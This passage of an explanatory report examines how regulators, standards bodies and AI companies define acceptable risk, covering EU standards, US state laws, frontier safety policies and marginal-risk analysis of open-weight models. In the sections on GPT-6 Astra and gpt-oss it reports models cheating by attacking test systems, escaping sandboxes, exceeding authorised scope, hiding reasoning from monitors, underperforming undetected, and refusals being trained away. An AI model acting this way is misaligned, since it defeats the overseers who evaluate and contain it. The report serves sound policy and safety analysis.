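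If CEN-CENELEC use their 2025 shortcut to skip the formal vote on this draft, any comments asking for a stated level would have to wait for the next version.

The postponement of the high-risk duties gives the committee limited extra time. According to Legal 500, legislators set fixed dates that do not depend on when standards are published. If there is no cited standard when the duties start to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027, a provider will have to argue from Article 9 itself that its residual risk is acceptable. A tool already on the market by then comes under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Some vendors may therefore hurry to launch before the deadline, but a tool that its developer keeps redesigning will soon come under the act.

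### The acceptance step in the EU code of practice

The act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Their providers already have duties, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Exemptions for open-source models do not remove the systemic-risk duties. A provider can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the July 2025 voluntary code of practice.

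Under that chapter, a signatory writes down how it will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add estimates of the risk itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

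For example, a signatory might define three tiers for cyber attacks. A model in the lowest tier can find known flaws in small programs, one in the middle tier can find new flaws in widely used software, and one in the top tier can attack a company's network without human help. The signatory might accept the middle tier with certain safeguards and treat the top tier as unacceptable. The code leaves this choice to the signatory, but the signatory has to justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

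A signatory also has to include a safety margin, because its assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or a safeguard may work less well outside the laboratory. A signatory might therefore treat a model that is close to the top tier as if it were already there. The code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but doesn't specify its size.

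The signatory may go ahead with development or release only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. This is stricter than a duty to keep records because a model can fail the assessment, but the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself.

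The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. Providers have to allocate four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This could stop the team that wants to launch a model from being the only one to assess it. The Commission's AI Office receives the signatory's safety framework and can question the outcome or carry out its own evaluation, but it too has no set level of acceptable risk to apply.

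The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the list, so several leading publishers of open weights had made no commitment under the code, although Mistral and IBM, which also publish weights, had signed. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the act and show by other means that they do.

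### The international standards and NIST

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to set criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. Management must approve the residual risks. An auditor can certify that the organisation has met these requirements, but the certificate doesn't show how much risk the organisation accepts.

ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risk but sets no requirements that an auditor could certify. It builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. By that definition, a biased hiring tool may be a risk mainly because the vendor could lose customers, whereas the European draft addresses the danger to the applicant. The European Commission cited a fundamental difference in the understanding of "risk" when it found ISO/IEC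 42001 unsuitable for the act's quality management duty.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It can help an organisation prioritise risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST does recommend stopping development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. The organisation still has to decide when it has reached that point.

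### What the state laws forbid

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law does not set a maximum probability for such an incident.

Large developers must instead publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how they review their safeguards before deployment. A developer can set a lenient threshold and still comply, as long as it follows its framework and doesn't mislead anyone about the risk. If it sets a strict threshold and ignores it, it breaks the law, even if its model is safer than a compliant competitor's.

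The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows California's disclosure model.

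The word "unreasonable" doesn't set a numeric limit either, but it would have let a court reject the developer's own judgment. Courts are used to deciding what a reasonable person would have done, and in an enforcement case a court could have examined whether a release was too dangerous even if the developer had followed its plan in full. Under a disclosure law, a court is more likely to examine whether the developer did what it had promised.

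### Is the missing number a weakness?

Defenders of the European approach say that a general standard covers systems that have too little in common to share a limit. Bisconti and Galisai add that tests for properties such as bias or manipulation depend heavily on context, so a single score can mislead. Harm to fundamental rights is particularly hard to quantify. A committee that had to agree on a number might choose a lenient one. In a cited standard, a lenient number could be worse than none, because every provider that met it would benefit from the presumption of conformity.

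Critics can answer that, without a number in the standard, outsiders cannot verify what matters most, which is whether a firm's limit is strict enough. An inspector can check that Firm B set a limit, dated it, collected evidence and ran the test, but has no benchmark for judging five points too many. A customer who knows only that both firms follow the same standard cannot tell how they differ. Firm A also pays for retraining that Firm B avoids, so the looser limit gives Firm B a competitive advantage.

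Requiring vendors to publish their levels of acceptable risk would address much of this objection without requiring them all to use the same level. If both vendors had to disclose their limits and how they handle uncertainty, employers could compare them and equality bodies could challenge the worst. The AI Act requires a provider to give users information about a system's accuracy and known risks, but does not explicitly require it to publish its acceptance criteria. California's law requires more disclosure on this point, but only for frontier models.

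Bisconti and Galisai propose a general standard that defines families of tests and leaves "hooks" where each sector's standard could insert its own limits. A clinical standard for software that helps sort patients by urgency could set how many serious cases it must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. It could also require the software's stated confidence to be equally reliable across groups of patients. A rail standard could use the same tests with different limits. For hiring, employers, unions and equality bodies could argue over the largest acceptable gap before Firm A and Firm B ran their tests.

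This is the most promising way to fill the gap for systems with a known use. But it would take time, and the general standard is already years late. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that the sector's regulator and the digital regulator might each assume the other was checking a particular control. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. That could suit a general-purpose model that its developer hosts, but not one whose weights are public.

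### Who sits on the European committee?

The committee's most important decision may be to let providers set the level of acceptable risk, as the draft does. It is hard to find out who took part in that decision. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting.

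The European Commission replied that it has no official statistics on the experts in JTC 21. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This suggests that industry doesn't simply control the committee, but "independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies, and the complaint asked consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount also can't show who writes the text or has time to attend every meeting.

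Some groups outside large industry have important roles. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, leads the working group for prEN 18228. A trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also take part. No organisation named by the Commission specifically represents developers of open models, though some of these developers may have sent experts through their national bodies.

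Taking part mostly takes time, over several years. Buying the draft from DIN costs at least €173.40, a small expense for a company but a nuisance for a volunteer. The EU covers much of the cost for the four organisations with a formal role in standard-setting. Its yearly grants average €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, but this money has to cover all their standards work, not just AI. The European Commission says the StandICT.eu programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, roughly €8,000 each on average. A company that pays an engineer to work on AI standards full time can contribute far more hours.

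The October 2025 acceleration plan may have given more influence to those already involved. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the small drafting groups were to consist of already active experts. This is a sensible way to finish a late text, but it gives newcomers less chance to influence it.

The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair objection to excluding people with an interest, but it does not explain why those interests shouldn't be public.

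European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but considered access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants unresolved. The Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but had taken no position on these documents. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. She had asked the Commission in November to ensure greater transparency, after the German enquiry on prEN 18228 had closed.

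## How do AI companies decide that a model is safe enough to release?

The largest developers make this decision under policies they wrote themselves. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and Meta a Frontier AI Framework. The procedure is much the same in all four. The company picks a severe harm, defines an ability that would make that harm more likely, and tests whether the model has that ability. If it does, the company adds safeguards and decides whether they are enough to release the model.

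### From a feared harm to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company closely tracks an AI ability if it could plausibly cause such harm, testers can measure it, the harm was not possible with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement meet these conditions. Help with nuclear weapons does not, so OpenAI lists it for further study.

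OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each ability it tracks. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process on its own.

Testers then try to bring out everything the model can do, including tasks it first refuses, because a user may find a way around a refusal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, includes this kind of thorough testing among the features that company policies share. Testers can't ask a novice to make a pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes and infer the real risk from the results.

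At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse and security controls against theft of the model's weights before release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified what those safeguards have to achieve. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

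The choice of threshold and the interpretation of "sufficient" both imply an accepted level of risk. Suppose 2 out of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for the weapons task without the model, and 5 out of 100 complete it with the model (the figures are invented). If the company decides that three extra successes are not "meaningful" help, the model stays below the threshold and the public bears the added risk without special safeguards. If the company decides that the help is meaningful, it has to add safeguards until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Testers might then get past the safeguards once in 500 attempts, and somebody has to decide whether that rate is low enough.

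OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means in practice to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure clearer but objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance. Without one, an outsider can't tell which test result would have stopped a release.

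### Four policies side by side

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 policy, and the policy versions that Google DeepMind and Meta published in February 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber attacks; automated AI research; deceptive AI | Cyber attacks; chemical and biological weapons |
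| Trigger | A threshold for what the model can do or how people use it | High or Critical ability | The minimum ability needed to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path | Significant help with a threat scenario, or being the one thing that makes it possible |
| Safeguards | Listed protections, plus goals the company grades in public | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Security for the weights, and a safety case before general release | No release at the lower level; a stop to development at the upper one |
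| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | Senior leaders |
| If rivals do less | Keeps its own plan, without promising the stricter industry-wide measures | May adjust its requirements | May not adopt every measure | No separate rule, but the upper trigger depends on what other tools allow |

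The same model can trigger one company's rules and not another's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyber attack capabilities, which caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from its critical risks in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September.

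The companies also leave themselves some room to change their safety requirements if competitors are less careful. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

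Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay a model that could automate its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, provided that it has a clear lead or that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve any decision to proceed that rests heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add to what others already pose.

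Each exception makes sense for the company that wrote it, but together they let the least careful developer lower the others' standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a limit. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

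### GPT-6 Astra, released at "Critical"

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model.

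OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials run by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

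OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Outsiders can't easily check whether this satisfied the rule, because the published framework contained no finished Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

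OpenAI had to protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added filters and monitoring, and restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with plans to widen access for defenders later. OpenAI acknowledged that the checks would also interrupt some legitimate security work. In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% for the filters and monitoring to catch, and OpenAI did not publish a failure rate at which it would have withheld the model.

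OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions using a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning the model writes before acting, and can stop it automatically.

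That monitoring became less dependable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected. This makes its clean record in the cheating test somewhat weaker evidence. OpenAI points out that testers had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These are fair reasons to think Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is a low standard.

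### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. Press reports in late September said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, gives Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

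This is evidence that the procedure can stop a commercially valuable release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and outsiders still can't see how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September, depended on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and then use them. The upper threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it could replace one of the specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded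 team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 between the two thresholds.

A model in that position needs what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections. These include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. Above the upper threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as these to a wider range of uses and to help policymakers prepare for the most worrying threats, but it does not promise to withhold the model. The classification therefore affected how much the filters had to cover more than it affected whether Anthropic could release Opus 5.5.

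Anthropic had revised the upper threshold in May, four months before the launch, to better match the danger the company had in mind. The change may well have been an improvement, and the company recorded it in a public changelog. But readers can learn little from a model's position between two thresholds unless they know which version of the thresholds applied.

### How an outside group graded the policies

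*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) grades the safety policies of twelve companies. The researchers work at or with SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They gave each company a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them.

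Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would reach 54% overall, with 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but they would still have much to work out about how to judge risk.

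All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. They often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

The percentages have limitations. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a written commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgment. The criteria also came from a framework that SaferAI researchers had helped write, so a company with a different approach could score lower for that reason. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced two months later. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on the scoring and the choice of criteria, because readers can check whether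 a policy states a maximum risk.

### Starting from the risk instead

Stelling and colleagues want companies to begin with a risk threshold, which combines a probability with a severity, and derive their capability thresholds from it. A company might decide that its model should add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over a thousand people. For small probabilities, a simple model of the added risk is:

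added yearly risk ≈ *N* × *s* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of people who would try to misuse the model in a year, *s* is the share who get past the safeguards, and *u* is how much the model's help raises each person's chance of carrying out the attack.

Suppose *N* is 1,000 and the safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000 of these people (all the figures are invented). The added risk then stays within the limit if *u* is at most 1 in 10,000, which is the capability threshold for those safeguards. If tests show that a new model raises the chance of success by 1 in 100, the company must either improve its safeguards until they let through at most 1 in 100,000 people or withhold the model. In practice, testers would measure *u* through a proxy, such as the score on a laboratory task.

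As with other numerical limits on AI risk, the objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. The number of people who would attempt such an attack could be 10 or 100,000. With *u* at 1 in 100, the safeguards would have to hold back all but 1 in 1,000 in the first case and all but 1 in 10 million in the second. Success on a laboratory task is also an imperfect predictor of success with a weapon. According to its changelog, Anthropic replaced a fixed sixfold buffer in its testing rules with more general requirements in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

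Even if it states no risk tolerance, a company that releases a model whose safeguards let through 1 in 1,000 attempts at misuse is acting as if few people will try. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance would let outsiders notice when a company relaxed its standards.

### Safety cases

Some companies now ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. To argue that the risk of a chatbot helping someone make biological weapons is acceptable, a developer might claim that malicious users can't get past the safeguards and that thieves can't steal the model's weights. Results from red teams, which test the system by attacking it, would support the first claim, and a security audit would support the second. A reviewer could then look for weaknesses in the argument, such as a red team that worked only in English.

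Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common arguments. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. OpenAI could not argue that Astra lacked dangerous cyber skills. It had to rely on safeguards and on the model's good behaviour in tests, so the decline in monitoring matters a great deal.

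A safety case makes the reasoning easier to challenge, but someone still has to decide what "acceptable" means. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" at each threshold, but the company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

### Are the companies overconfident?

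The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superhuman AI would probably end in disaster. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in MIRI's series of signed essays, reviews five company policies published between 2023 and early 2025. They argue that the policies treat test results as if they settled what a model can do. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a user may find a better method or the model may be hiding what it can do. To make the point, they insert phrases such as "we believe" into the companies' sentences about which models are dangerous.

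Collman and colleagues also object that listing foreseeable dangers is different from estimating the total risk. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because it did not understand the subject well enough, yet promised to make a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues see these statements as incompatible. They want each company to estimate the chance that it has overlooked a dangerous ability, failed to detect one or failed to contain one, and to state how much risk remains. They would accept a rough guess if the company updated it.

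Later company documents address part of this. Anthropic now concedes that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It has committed to publishing a report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It has also committed to acknowledging when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one unexpected failure need not lead to disaster. It adopted much of this approach after the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI says showed that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models. This lends some support to MIRI researchers' criticism that companies trust safeguards too much before they fail.

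Anthropic's more basic reply is about competition. Collman and colleagues would have a company stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits, but Anthropic thinks the world could become more dangerous if one company stops while others continue. That may be a good reason to keep going, but it isn't a reason to withhold the risk estimate.

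## Should a model be judged by its total risk or by the risk it adds?

Anthropic argues that it shouldn't pause on its own because doing so would change little, whereas its critics at MIRI look at the total danger. Developers that publish weights usually reason as Anthropic does, claiming that a release is acceptable because it adds little risk.

The usual name for that change is marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline

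The baseline is the state of the world the developer uses for comparison. A limit on total risk needs no baseline because it only requires that risk to stay below a fixed level after the release.

A release can fail a test of total risk but pass a test of added risk, or the reverse. Suppose the limit on total risk is a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year (an invented figure). If the risk is already 3%, a release that adds no risk still breaks the limit. If the risk is 0.1% and a release raises it to 1%, the release stays within the limit even though it makes a catastrophe ten times as likely.

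### Where the measure came from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) brought marginal risk into the debate about open weights. Its 25 authors came from universities and from organisations such as Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Meta and Mozilla, several of which publish or host open models. They objected that warnings about open models often described dangers that already existed. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens, but so can a web search.

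They proposed a procedure for each kind of misuse and tried it on sexual images of real people made without their consent. The analyst first describes the threat, which here comes mostly from individuals altering photographs of people they know or of public figures. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 such images of women. Third, the analyst lists existing defences, such as a non-profit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

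The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, people with no technical skill could use the result, and there were already real victims. The analyst also considers how easily society could defend against the new risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was not feasible, but platforms could act against the images and models tailored to make them. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case.

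They reached the opposite conclusion about software that automatically finds security flaws. They judged the added risk low because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and the team knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. This judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly favour attackers. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it needs checking again now that a model such as GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws.

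When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They meant that those studies hadn't shown an increase in risk, not that they were wrong. This is a useful check on alarm, but a lack of evidence that a model adds risk is weak evidence that it adds none. They also acknowledged that their procedure misses dangers nobody has thought of, and that it can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits.

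The US government took up the idea the same year. A presidential order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on powerful models with public weights. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already published. Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and others had urged it to focus on marginal risk.

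NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Taken alone, its conditions would leave out any danger that open and closed models share equally. But the agency also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It wanted both shared and added risks managed, though not necessarily in the same way.

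NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that a release is dangerous may arrive only after the release. It nevertheless recommended monitoring and advised against restricting open weights at that time. The Benton Institute's summary of the recommendations, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, includes a proposal to measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones. If the lag is short, the government would have little time to act on what it learned from closed models.

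### The choice of baseline

Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a weapons task, and 50 succeed with help from a new open-weight model. The developer will accept up to 10 more successes than the baseline. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Baseline: what the novices could use instead | Successes without the new model | Added by the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
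| Books, with no AI or search engine | 10 | 40 | Fail |
| A search engine | 20 | 30 | Fail |
| Everything available in 2023 | 25 | 25 | Fail |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards working | 30 | 20 | Fail |
| The best open-weight model | 45 | 5 | Pass |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards bypassed | 60 | None | Pass |

The model and the test are the same in every row, so a developer that picks its baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that the model passes.

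The two rows for the closed model show where open and closed developers are most likely to disagree. A closed developer will say that its filters stop most misuse, so an open model of equal ability adds a lot of risk. An open developer can reply that determined users get past the filters. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, and wanted analysts to examine how well its defences work. The right figure lies between the two rows, and finding it requires attack tests on the closed model that outsiders may not be able to run in full.

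Companies measure added risk against different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, distinguishes baselines fixed at a past date from those based on whatever is available now. Anthropic measured its models' abilities against a fixed 2023 baseline before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Microsoft compares a model with current tools, including open-weight models. Meta looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, do not already make possible. The same laboratory result could therefore count as a large added risk under Anthropic's old policy and a small one under Meta's.

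A limit on marginal risk works much like a limit on total risk if the baseline is fixed. If the risk in 2023 was 1% and the allowance is 0.1 percentage points, the rule permits any release that leaves the total at or below 1.1%. If the baseline is the current risk instead, the permitted total rises whenever that risk does.

### Ten releases that each add a little

Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and that a release passes if it raises the current figure by no more than a tenth (the numbers are invented). The first release takes the risk from 1% to 1.1%. The second may raise it by a tenth of 1.1%, to 1.21%. If ten releases each use their full allowance, the risk becomes:

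1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

Every release has passed, but the risk is now more than two and a half times its starting level. The allowance has also grown, from 0.1 percentage points for the first developer to about 0.24 for the tenth, because each developer may add a tenth of the existing risk.

With a baseline fixed at the start, the total could never exceed 1.1%. The first release would have used the whole allowance, so the second would have failed.

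The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". Open weights make it harder to reverse, because an open release that turns out to be a mistake stays in the baseline for every later release.

The fixed baseline can also block releases without reducing risk. Suppose a developer ignores the rule and publishes a model that raises the risk to 2%, and a second developer then builds an equivalent one. The total exceeds the 1.1% limit, so the second developer must keep its model private. The risk still stays at 2%, because anyone planning an attack can download the first model. Hospitals and small firms also lose an alternative that might have been cheaper or better documented. The Forum adds that the threat can change for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case a 2023 baseline would be out of date.

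This is the best argument for marginal risk, because a decision can only be judged by what it changes. But it assumes the two models are equivalent. A second model with the same test scores may run on cheaper hardware, make fewer mistakes or be easier to retrain, and so reach people who could not use the first. The ten-release example assumes the models are not equivalent. If the later models duplicate the first, they add almost nothing, and the risk never gets near 2.6%. A developer has to compare its model with others in detail to establish which situation it is in.

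### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI published one of the most detailed comparisons of this kind in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the larger model. Earlier open developers had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, since an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing.

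They therefore made the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training methods, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to do better at biology with a web browser, and another to solve security puzzles like those in hacking competitions. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the High threshold in that area.

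OpenAI assessed total risk by comparing gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. For marginal risk, it compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the testers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. That corresponds to the last row of the table above.

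The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but scored below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

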